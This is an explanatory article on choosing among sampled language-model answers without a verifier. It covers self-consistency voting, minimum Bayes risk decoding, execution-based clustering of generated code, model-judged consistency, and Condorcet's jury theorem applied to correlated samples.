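# Majority voting and self-consistency: choosing among sampled answers without a verifier

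## How majority voting over sampled answers works

Majority voting is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model by asking it the same question many times and returning the most common answer. It needs no answer key and no second system to judge the answers. In the best-known version, called self-consistency, the model writes out a chain of reasoning before each answer, and only the final answers count as votes. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It raised the accuracy of the models of the time by up to 24 percentage points on tests of school arithmetic. Newer models gain much less on such tests, but researchers still use the plain vote as a baseline for more sophisticated ways of combining samples.

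### Sampling and temperature

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one word, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats until it picks an end marker.

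The program can take the most probable token every time, which is greedy decoding, or it can sample, picking a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "that" has 0.08, sampling picks "all" about 44 times in a hundred and "that" about eight times. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the usual method for large models, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

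Temperature is a setting that makes the random pick more or less adventurous. The network first computes a raw score u for each token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(token i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ),

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the four words have the probabilities above. At 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" sinks to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has 0.95 and the result is close to greedy decoding, which is why people use "temperature 0" as another name for greedy decoding. At 10 the four words are almost level, between 0.27 and 0.23.

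Repeated runs diverge because each sampled token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities. If one run starts a solution with "first subtract" and another with "first divide", the probabilities of later tokens differ, and the two runs may reach different answers.

A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes running one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches, and batch size, which changes with the load, slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic. When the company replaced the routines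 responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical. People who use majority voting don't rely on this effect, but set the temperature above zero so that the samples differ.

### The answer distribution and the vote

Fix the prompt and the sampling settings. Every possible final answer then has some definite probability of coming out at the end of a run, and these probabilities together are the answer distribution. Many different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer a is a sum over all of them:

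p(a) = Σ_r P(r, a | prompt),

where r runs over the chains of reasoning that lead to a. The answer with the highest probability is the modal answer, or mode. Nothing in this definition refers to truth, and the mode may be a mistake. It also belongs to one particular combination of model, prompt and settings. Reword the question or change the temperature, and the probabilities shift, sometimes far enough to give a different mode.

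Computing the sum directly is infeasible because there are too many possible chains. Instead, we can sample chains and use the fraction that end in a to estimate p(a). Self-consistency does this in five steps.

1. Write a prompt that gets the model to reason before it answers. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, in a format that ends with "The answer is" and the result.
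2. Draw n complete responses from that same prompt at a temperature above zero, each independent of the others.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and set the reasoning aside. Their program took the first number after "The answer is".
4. Count how often each distinct answer occurs.
5. Return the answer with the highest count.

Majority voting returns the answer a that maximizes Σ_i 1(a_i = a), where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if sample i ended in a and 0 otherwise.

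Take an invented example. Maya buys three packs of 12 pencils, gives 8 pencils to her brother and shares the rest equally with a friend. How many does she keep? The right answer is 14, and seven samples might look like this:

| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 8 = 28; 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 × 12 = 36; half of 36 is 18 (forgets the brother) | 18 |
| 3 | Half of 36 is 18; half of the 8 given away is 4; 18 − 4 = 14 | 14 |
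| 4 | Half of 36 is 18; 18 − 8 = 10 (takes the whole gift from Maya's half) | 10 |
| 5 | 12 + 12 + 12 = 36, so 18 each (forgets the brother) | 18 |
| 6 | One pack loses 8 and has 4 left; 24 + 4 = 28; half is 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 3 × 12 = 38 (a slip); 38 − 8 = 30; 30 ÷ 2 = 15 | 15 |

The answer 14 appears three times, 18 appears twice, and 10 and 15 appear once each, so the procedure returns 14. Samples 1, 3 and 6 reach 14 through different reasoning, but only their final answers are counted. Another seven samples from the same model could easily produce a tie or give 18 the most votes.

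Greedy decoding, by contrast, follows a single route. Suppose (the numbers are again invented, and routes that differ only in wording count as one) that the most probable route of all is the careless one that halves 36 and stops, with probability 0.20, and that a second route to 18 has 0.08. Four routes lead to 14, with probabilities 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. The remaining 0.27 goes to other slips. The likeliest single route ends in 18, but 14 has a total of 0.45 against 0.28 and is the mode. A greedy run can therefore return 18 while a vote over enough samples returns 14. (Greedy decoding need not find the likeliest whole route either, since the best token at one step can lead away from it.)

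Wang and colleagues give a real example from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. One sampled response computed 60 − 20 − 15, another located the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, and both got the correct answer, 25. The method relies on the hypothesis that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. It can fail when several samples make the same easy mistake, as the two that forgot Maya's brother did.

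Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole response did not improve on a plain count when Wang and colleagues tested it with PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The plain count scored 74.4%, votes weighted by length-adjusted probability 74.1%, and votes weighted by raw probability 59.9%. They found that the length-adjusted probabilities of different responses were nearly equal, so those weights changed little. Weighting also counts probability twice, though this reason is not theirs, because sampling already produces probable responses more often.

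The winner needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer. In the pencil example, 14 wins with three votes out of seven, about 43%, and no answer has a majority. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of samples, the winner always has a majority, but it may not when wrong answers can spread over several options. The method is still called "majority voting", though *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), a single-author preprint on two small models, refers to the plurality answer. Any implementation also has to decide how to treat responses from which the program can extract no answer and how to break ties. Bahuguna drops such responses (between 0.5% and 1.4% of them) instead of counting them as wrong, and breaks ties by alphabetical order, which is unrelated to which answer is correct.

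### Doing without a verifier

Best-of-n is closely related to voting. It also draws n candidates, but it scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction between best-of-n, which ranks the candidates, and consensus methods, which use the agreement among them. The difference matters most for rare answers. If only one of the seven samples had reached 14, a good scorer could still have picked it out, even though a vote could not.

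Best-of-n depends heavily on the quality of its scorer. Wang and colleagues tested a version that scored each response by the probability the model assigned to it. With the same number of samples, this improved accuracy much less than voting did. A trained scorer does better but adds a training step. OpenAI researchers had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 7,500 examples and reached 35% on GSM8K, and adding a second model of the same size, trained to verify solutions, raised that to 55%. Self-consistency reached 74.4% with no additional training, but it used a larger model, so the difference cannot be attributed to voting alone.

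An external verifier judges an answer by something other than the samples. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a test suite that runs a program, and a formal proof checker that accepts or rejects a proof. Voting without an external verifier uses neither of these to choose an answer, nor does it use an answer key, human markers or a reward model. In its plain form, it also doesn't ask the same model to grade its own answers. Experimenters use an answer key only after the vote, to measure how often the winning answer was right.

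Majority voting needs answers that a program can extract and match, so that "14", "14 pencils" and "fourteen" count as the same answer. Wang and colleagues limit the method to questions whose answer comes from a fixed set. In *PoTRE* (2026), a study of reasoning methods, exact string matching was enough on structured tasks, but open-ended finance questions needed another model call to find the most common answer, which reintroduces a judge.

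The samples also have to vary, since seven copies of one response carry no more information than one. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared ordinary sampling with beam search on UL2, a small Google model. Beam search keeps only the few most probable partial texts, so its responses resemble one another. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, voting over ten responses scored 25.3% with sampling and 21.2% with beam search.

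### The 2022 experiments and what came after

Wang and colleagues tested four models: UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion, in two versions) and PaLM. They sampled at temperature 0.5 for UL2 and LaMDA and 0.7 for the others, drew 40 responses per question, and averaged the results over ten runs. The baseline was one greedy response with the same reasoning prompt. These are the results for the two strongest models, in percent correct:

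| Benchmark | PaLM, greedy → vote | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002), greedy → vote |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 56.5 → 74.4 | 60.1 → 78.0 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8 → 48.3 | 39.8 → 52.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 79.0 → 86.6 | 75.8 → 86.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 75.3 → 81.6 | 73.4 → 79.8 |
| ARC-challenge (science questions) | 85.2 → 88.7 | 83.6 → 87.5 |
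| CommonsenseQA | 79.0 → 80.7 | 79.0 → 81.5 |

The gains from voting are large on arithmetic and modest on common sense. Cai and colleagues compare PaLM's gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K with its gain of 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, and note that voting reduces variation between samples but may not correct an error that most samples share. They rightly add that one cannot tell from two benchmark scores whether variation or shared errors explain these results.

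Weak models gained little from majority voting. UL2's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. It stayed at 0% on a task of joining the last letters of four words, and at chance on a coin-flip puzzle (50.4% before voting, 50.5% after).

A single sampled response is often worse than the greedy one, so majority voting has to make up that loss before it improves on greedy decoding. UL2, for example, scored 19.7% on AQuA with one sample and 23.6% with greedy decoding, and it passed the greedy score only when the vote covered several samples.

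Sampling helps majority voting by varying the reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran LaMDA on GSM8K with the worked examples in 40 different orders, decoded each prompt greedily, and took a majority vote over the answers. This scored 19.2%, barely above the 17.1% of a single greedy run, while a vote over 40 sampled responses to one prompt scored 27.7%.

All of these models are long out of date, and so are the gains reported for them. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested the method on two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, using 20 samples raised the smaller model's score by 0.4 points. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the larger model scored 98% with one response and 99.6% with 15.

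Loo concludes that the method is mostly wasteful on problems like these. That seems right about token use, since 15 samples take about 15 times as many tokens as one. But the larger model could gain only two points and gained 1.6 of them, which amounts to a few questions. The study is also small and has a single author. It used a second model to choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so it tests a variant of the 2022 procedure.

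Majority voting is still used as a baseline on harder tests. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, compared it with weighted voting on five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks. Their weighting method reached the accuracy where the plain vote levels off, using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. They took this plateau as given, and Wang and colleagues had already advised that five or ten samples bring most of the benefit.

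This record raises the questions of why the gains stop, when the most common answer is correct rather than just the model's most frequent mistake, and whether choosing the most common answer is a form of optimization, as picking the highest-scoring of n candidates clearly is.

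## Agreement when answers cannot be matched exactly

Majority voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. Forty essays sampled on one question will almost certainly be forty different texts with one vote each, and summaries have the same problem. Voting on proofs fails for the opposite reason. Every attempted proof of a theorem ends in the same statement, so a vote on the last line is unanimous and doesn't help identify which proof is sound.

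Two programs with different variable names and structure can return the same output for every input, while changing "<" to "<=" can break a correct program. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) show how this affects vote counting. If a model writes each of two equivalent programs 30% of the time, matching their text gives two answers with 30% each, although the model produces their shared behaviour 60% of the time.

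Wang and colleagues suggested that voting could extend to open-ended text with a good measure of whether two responses agree. Given such a measure, we can define a candidate's agreement as its average similarity to the other responses sampled for the same question.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the candidate with the highest expected similarity to the other responses the model could give. The idea comes from statistical decision theory. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied it to translation long before researchers used majority voting on chains of reasoning.

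Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, give the formula in its general form. Let L(y, y′) be the loss from returning y′ when y would have been the right response. The risk of y′ is its expected loss,

R(y′) = Σ_y p(y | x) L(y, y′),

where x is the prompt and the sum runs over every response the model could write. The probabilities p(y | x) are the model's own. A low risk therefore means that a response is close to what the model tends to write, which is a good sign only if what the model tends to write is close to the truth.

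Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so in practice we draw n samples y_1, …, y_n and average over those. It is also more convenient to work with a similarity G, the negative of the loss, and to look for the highest value:

ŷ = argmax_{y′} (1/n) Σ_i G(y_i, y′),

where y′ runs over the same n samples.

Now let G be 1 if two responses have the same final answer and 0 if they don't. The sum then counts the samples whose final answer matches that of y′, so the response with the highest sum gives the most frequent answer, just as in a plain vote. In Maya's pencil problem, each of the three responses that end in 14 scores 3/7, the two that end in 18 score 2/7, and the others 1/7. This equivalence also helps explain why sampling beat beam search in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Bertsch and colleagues point out that independent samples give an unbiased estimate of the probabilities in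 the formula, while beam search does not.

With a graded similarity, the winner can differ from the most frequent text. Suppose a model answers the question "Why did the bridge close?" four times. (The texts and the similarities are invented.)

| Sample | Text | Similarity to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge closed because of a flood. | – | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
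| 2 | The bridge closed because of a flood. | 1.0 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The bridge closed because a flood damaged a pier. | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 4 | A damaged pier forced the bridge to close. | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | – | 0.40 |

A vote on exact strings returns the first text, which has two votes out of four. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns sample 3, which appears only once but has something in common with all the others. (The averages leave out each sample's similarity to itself. Including it would add the same amount to every row and change nothing in the order.)

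The chosen answer depends heavily on the similarity measure and reflects that measure's flaws. Bertsch and colleagues collect several examples from machine translation. BLEU, a score based on shared runs of words, favours short sentences, and so does decoding that relies on it. COMET, a neural score, is not very sensitive to names and numbers, and translations selected with it contain more mistakes in both. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) shows that the similarity measure can include a reward model's score, but this again requires a separate scorer.

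Another limit is that the chosen answer is always one of the sampled texts. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this for responses with a structure that a program can aggregate, by directly computing the response with the lowest risk. There is no tractable way to do that for raw prose, so the best option is to pick the most central sample.

### Comparing programs by what they do

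Code allows an unusually exact measure of similarity, because we can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) used this to choose among programs sampled from Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The method picks the program that agrees with the most other samples, where two programs agree only if their outputs match on every test input. A program that crashes agrees with no other program, even one that also crashes. The method needs test inputs but not their correct outputs. On Spider, a set of English questions to translate into database queries, choosing among 25 samples this way gave the right result 63.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for greedy decoding.

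Two programs either match or don't, so the pool divides into clusters with identical behaviour, and the rule returns a program from the largest cluster. *CoSPlay* (2026) reaches the same rule by adding up agreements between pairs. If no run ends in an error, a cluster of g programs tested on R inputs scores g(g − 1)R, so the largest cluster always has the highest score. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) relaxes the exact-match requirement and groups programs by the distance between their recorded outputs, errors and exit codes.

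Grouping programs by their outputs can put a faulty program in the same cluster as a correct one if the inputs don't expose the fault. For example, two programs that should return the largest number in a list might differ only in where they start their search, one from the first element and the other from zero. Both return 7 for the list 3, 7, 2, but the second wrongly returns 0 for a list of only negative numbers. Unless the inputs include such a list, the two programs share a cluster, and the method may return the faulty one.

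Ravuri and Amarasinghe quantify the risk that random inputs fail to distinguish two different programs. If the programs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, the probability that m random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − δ)^m. For δ = 5%, that is about 8% with 50 inputs and 0.6% with 100. Random inputs are therefore likely to expose common differences, but thousands of them could still miss a bug that shows up only on an empty list.

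Choosing good test inputs matters more than refining the voting rule. Jiang, Yi and Zhu tested this on Google's Gemini models in the preprint *Semantic Voting* (2026). They asked the model to name kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list of negative numbers, and then to write several examples of each. With one fixed pool of programs from Gemini 3 Flash, clustering on these inputs solved 97.2% of problems, against 89.4% with random inputs and 86.6% with only the examples from the problem description. Three voting rules (largest cluster, pairwise agreement, and a vote weighted by how often each program ran without error) scored within 1.4 points of each other whichever inputs were used.

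The preprint's main result is that voting by behaviour beats "majority voting" by 19 to 52 points, but the majority vote it uses is very strict. That vote discards any program that crashes on even one generated input, and can end up with no programs at all. Taking the first program that parses is a more informative baseline, and voting by behaviour has little advantage over it. On MBPP+, a set of 378 basic Python problems, the largest-cluster rule beat that baseline in two of nine settings, tied in two and lost in five. Its scores ranged from 0.6 points above the baseline to 1.9 points below. Voting had little room to help because the 50 programs for a problem fell into fewer than two clusters on average, and the largest held 38 to 48 of them. Codex left far more room for improvement in 2022, as PaLM did on arithmetic.

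None of these methods needs an external verifier. The model can supply the inputs itself, the correct outputs don't have to be known, and running a program shows what its answer is, just as reading the number after "The answer is" does for arithmetic. Crashes are a small exception, because a crash is evidence against a program regardless of what the other samples do. Jiang and colleagues use this evidence by preferring clusters in which every run succeeded. The evidence is weak, but Shi and colleagues found that removing programs that failed to run substantially helped selection methods that otherwise ignored execution.

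AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, used a verifier to filter its samples, then voted among the rest without one. It first ran the samples on the example tests in the problem statement, which include the correct outputs, and this eliminated over 99% of the samples. It then clustered the remaining programs by their behaviour on generated inputs to choose ten to submit. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), clustering raised the largest model's solve rate on the test set from 27.7% to 29.6% with 100,000 samples per problem.

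Voting by behaviour also assumes that each input has one correct output. If a task accepts a list in any order, correct programs may split into several clusters and lose to a common mistake. Ravuri and Amarasinghe leave such tasks out. They also return a program only when its cluster is large enough (semantic entropy, a similar idea for prose, estimates how unsure a model is). On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style problems, this threshold cut the share of wrong programs among those returned from about 65% to 2%, but left many problems unanswered. They read through the remaining errors and found that the models had misread the problem. Running the programs cannot expose a misreading that most of the samples share.

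### Asking a model which response is most consistent

Prose has no separate output that a program can compare. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that has the language model do the comparison. The method draws several responses, numbers them and puts them all into one prompt, which ends with the instruction "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus." The model replies with a number, and the program returns that response. No one has to extract answers or define a similarity measure. When the question asked for a list of names and no two responses gave the same list, the model still picked the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

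Chen and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from two models that are now outdated, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On tasks where an ordinary vote was possible, the new method scored very close to it. The last column gives the score of a selector that always picks the best of the eight responses.

| Benchmark (model) | Greedy | Ordinary vote | Universal self-consistency | Perfect selector |
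|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, word problems (PaLM 2-L) | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| MATH, competition problems (PaLM 2-L) | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| BIRD-SQL, database queries (GPT-3.5) | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| ARCADE, data-science code (GPT-3.5) | 26.0 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| TruthfulQA, free-form answers (PaLM 2-L) | 62.1 | – | 67.7 | 93.8 |

On the two coding benchmarks, the ordinary vote compares execution results, and the model matched that vote's performance without running any code. On summaries of government reports, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, rose from 38.8 to 40.2. On TV episode summaries, ROUGE-1 rose from 30.6 to 31.7, but BERTScore, which compares meaning, fell from 58.7 to 58.3.

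However, accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 responses instead of eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting caused the drop. An ordinary vote can take any number of samples and, unlike this method, also yields a vote share.

Universal self-consistency uses no answer key or separately trained scorer, but whether it does without a verifier is debatable, because it relies on a judge that may choose on grounds other than agreement. Earlier research had found that language models favour responses in certain positions when they grade them. Chen and colleagues shuffled the order five times and the average scores barely moved, which is encouraging, though the picks on individual questions could still have changed. In a more telling experiment, they asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, and ROUGE-1 on government reports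 rose again, from 40.2 to 42.4. With that change, the procedure was no longer a vote, because the model was grading responses by a quality someone had specified.

### A learned measure of similarity

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, AAAI 2026) returns to averaging similarities, but with a learned similarity measure. Oh and Lee append six special tokens to each response and run the model over them to get a vector that summarizes the response. They train only these six tokens, so that responses with the same final answer get vectors pointing in similar directions. The training labels record which responses agree, so nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong.

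To choose a response, they compute the cosine similarity S_ij between every pair of vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) and give response i the score

w_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(S_ij / 0.5),

where N is the number of responses. The exponential makes close matches count for much more than loose ones. In the bridge example, it would give samples 1 and 2 a score of 4.07 and sample 3 a score of 3.86, so the repeated sentence would win after all. The weighting thus pulls the rule back towards the plain vote.

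Oh and Lee compared the method with others, using ten responses per question from three open models. The table shows average scores, in percent, across six short-answer and five long-answer benchmarks.

| Model | Short: ordinary vote | Short: universal | Short: latent | Long: universal | Long: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
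| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

On short answers, the learned similarity matched the ordinary vote. On long answers, it led universal self-consistency by less than a point, and on Qwen3 a simple word-overlap score beat both, with 75.4. The learned similarity's clearest advantage is that it added at most 0.9% to the running time, while universal self-consistency added 7% to 18%.

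Oh and Lee also measured how often each method picks a response from the largest group of matching answers, using GPT-4.1 to identify that group when answers were long. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the learned similarity method picked from it 93% to 97% of the time, and universal self-consistency 79% to 90%. On MATH with the smaller Llama model, universal self-consistency picked a majority answer on 72.2% of questions, compared with 64.2% expected from a random pick. In that case at least, asking a model for the most consistent response only loosely approximates a vote.

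Finding the majority more reliably didn't always produce better answers. On TruthfulQA with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the learned similarity picked from the largest group 94.1% of the time and universal self-consistency 86.5%, but universal self-consistency gave truthful answers more often, 50.6% against 48.8%. Oh and Lee attribute such cases to preferences built into the other methods' scoring. These preferences can evidently help as well as hurt, and a method that chooses purely by agreement has neither effect. The learned similarity needs no external verifier, since it measures only closeness between samples, but it requires training for each model.

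### A score that depends on the pool

All these methods, including the plain vote, score a candidate by its relation to the other candidates, so the same text can get a high score in one pool and a low score in another. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the medoid, the most central point in the pool. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the minimum Bayes risk score as a measure of how close a response is to the rest of the samples.

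In the bridge example, sample 4, the sentence about the damaged pier, came last. If it is removed, samples 1 and 2 average 0.80 and sample 3 averages 0.60, so the winner changes from sample 3 to the sentence repeated in samples 1 and 2. With graded similarity, a third text can therefore decide which of two others ranks higher. This can't happen in a plain vote, which only counts the copies of each answer, so removing a losing answer leaves the other counts unchanged.

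Best-of-n picks a winner with a reward model, which scores each response separately, so a response's score does not depend on the others in the pool. Adding ten copies of a response would not change its reward score but could easily make it win a vote. Bertsch and colleagues separate the candidates from the samples that score them, and show that the result is equivalent to range voting, an election in which every voter scores every candidate and the highest total wins. Most agreement methods use the same samples as both candidates and voters.

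The largest-cluster rule can return a wrong program even when the pool contains a correct one. Jiang and colleagues counted 119 such cases across their 18 settings. The model's samples were divided in these cases, with about 26 of the 50 programs in the largest cluster on average. Greedy decoding produced a correct program in 88 of the 119.

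## Condorcet's jury theorem and the independence of samples

Every method described so far uses agreement as a reason to prefer an answer. The classical argument for doing so comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who asked in 1785 when a majority of voters is more reliable than a single voter. We can apply his argument to a language model by counting each sampled response as a voter and its final answer as a vote.

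### Condorcet's theorem

Take a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters, n, so that there are no ties. Condorcet's theorem has two premises:

- Competence: each voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half.
- Independence: once we know the correct answer, learning how some voters voted tells us nothing about how the others will vote.

If both hold, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right rises towards certainty as n grows.

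A majority of three voters is correct if all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. Five voters reach 68.3%. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) gives 75.3% for 11 voters, 92.6% for 51 and 97.9% for 101.

The theorem holds because the fraction of voters who are right varies less in larger groups. This fraction averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 101 voters at p = 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.05, so the majority is wrong only if the fraction falls at least two standard deviations below its average.

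We can also work out what each extra pair of voters adds. Two newcomers change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote the other way. If there were 2m + 1 voters before, the majority's chance of being right changes by

C(2m+1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) · (2p − 1),

where C(2m+1, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of 2m + 1. At p = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 4.8 percentage points, going from three to five adds 3.5, and going from 29 to 31 adds only 0.8. The factor 2p − 1 is negative when p is below one half, and then every extra pair makes the majority worse. At p = 0.4, three voters are right 35.2% of the time, five 31.7%, and 101 only about 2%.

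### More than two answers

Most questions put to a language model have many possible wrong answers, and a sample may be right far less than half the time. List and Goodin prove a version of the theorem for plurality votes. Each voter chooses independently among k options, with the same probabilities as every other voter. If each voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

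Suppose the right answer has probability 0.30 and ten wrong answers have probability 0.07 each. A single sample is wrong 70% of the time. But among samples that give either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, 0.30/0.37, or 81%, are right, so the right answer beats each rival for the same reason that a majority of competent voters is right in Condorcet's theorem. With ties broken at random, a vote among three samples is right 34.8% of the time, a vote among five 46.3%, and a vote among 100 more than 99%. If the winner needed more than half of the votes, accuracy would instead fall as the number of samples grew, to 21.6% with three and 16.3% with five.

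If one wrong answer instead has probability 0.35 and five others have 0.07 each, a single sample is still right 30% of the time, but the vote goes to the most likely wrong answer more often as the number of samples grows. List and Goodin's calculations show how much the result depends on the probability of the most likely wrong answer. They count a tie for the most votes as a loss for the correct answer.

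| Probabilities (correct option first) | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 66.4% | 93.7% | 98.7% | nearly 100% |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% | 83.4% |
| 0.35, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 50.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 26.8% | 33.8% | 35.8% | 40.7% |

A group of voters who are each right 35% of the time but make different mistakes does better than a group who are each right 40% of the time but tend to make the same mistake.

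Real models are often right less than half the time on a question where a vote would still succeed. In the preprint *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 responses from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Only 20% of the problems had a majority of correct responses, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%.

For language models, the plurality theorem requires the model's most probable answer to be correct. Someone without an answer key doesn't know whether it is, so they can't use the theorem to decide whether to trust a particular vote.

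### Independence for a fixed question

Samples from one model are independent if the prompt, weights and settings stay fixed, because the program makes fresh random picks for every response and doesn't use one response to calculate another. The probability that one sample gives answer a and the next gives answer b is therefore p(a) · p(b), where p is the model's answer distribution. The model's training and blind spots affect p, which is the same for every sample, but they don't make the samples dependent on each other.

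A bent coin works the same way. If it lands heads 70% of the time, its tosses are still independent. Someone who doesn't know about the bend will expect more heads after seeing eight in ten tosses, but only because they have learned something about the coin. Similarly, ten samples with the answer 18 are a good reason to expect 18 from the eleventh. Statisticians call the samples conditionally independent, because they are independent given the answer distribution but not for an observer who doesn't know that distribution.

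Bay and Yearick tested whether this holds in practice. They had five separate runs with 256 responses per problem in each, so they could compare a problem's success rates across runs and subtract the variation expected from finite samples. The remaining correlation between responses from the same run was about 0.0007, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always right or wrong together. For a problem the model solves half the time, this corresponds to the true success rate varying by about 1.3 points from run to run, while chance alone moves the observed rate of a 256-response run by about three points.

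The result comes from one small model at one temperature, but it is what the sampling procedure should produce. It is useful as a check that the software did not make responses in a run depend on each other.

Difficulty, on the other hand, varies enormously from question to question. Take an invented benchmark in which the model solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. Pick a question at random and draw two responses. Both are right with a probability of (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45, whereas two independent responses with 60% accuracy would both be right only 36% of the time. The correlation between them is

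r = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)),

where θ is the success rate on a question and s is its average over all questions. Here that is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. The first response hasn't influenced the second. A correct first response just makes it more likely that we picked an easy question. On real benchmarks of school and competition mathematics, Bay and Yearick found values of r between about 0.4 and 0.6.

So we can't use a model's average accuracy as p in Condorcet's formula. If each question in the invented benchmark has only two possible answers, the majority of five votes is right 99.1% of the time on the easy questions and 16.3% of the time on the hard ones. The average is 57.7%, which is lower than the 60% for a single response. The formula gives 68.3% for p = 0.6.

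### The effective number of samples

Ten people from one household tell you less about a town than ten people from ten households, because people who live together resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula that Leslie Kish set out in 1965. Bay and Yearick apply it to repeated sampling, treating each question as a household and the responses to it as the household's members.

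Suppose that n responses are each right with probability s and that any two have the correlation r. The variance of the number of correct responses is the sum of n variances, each equal to s(1 − s), and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r · s(1 − s). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the fraction that are correct:

s(1 − s) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For independent responses the variance would be s(1 − s)/n. The correlated responses are therefore worth only

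n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. At r = 0.5, ten responses are worth 1.8 independent ones and 10,000 are worth two.

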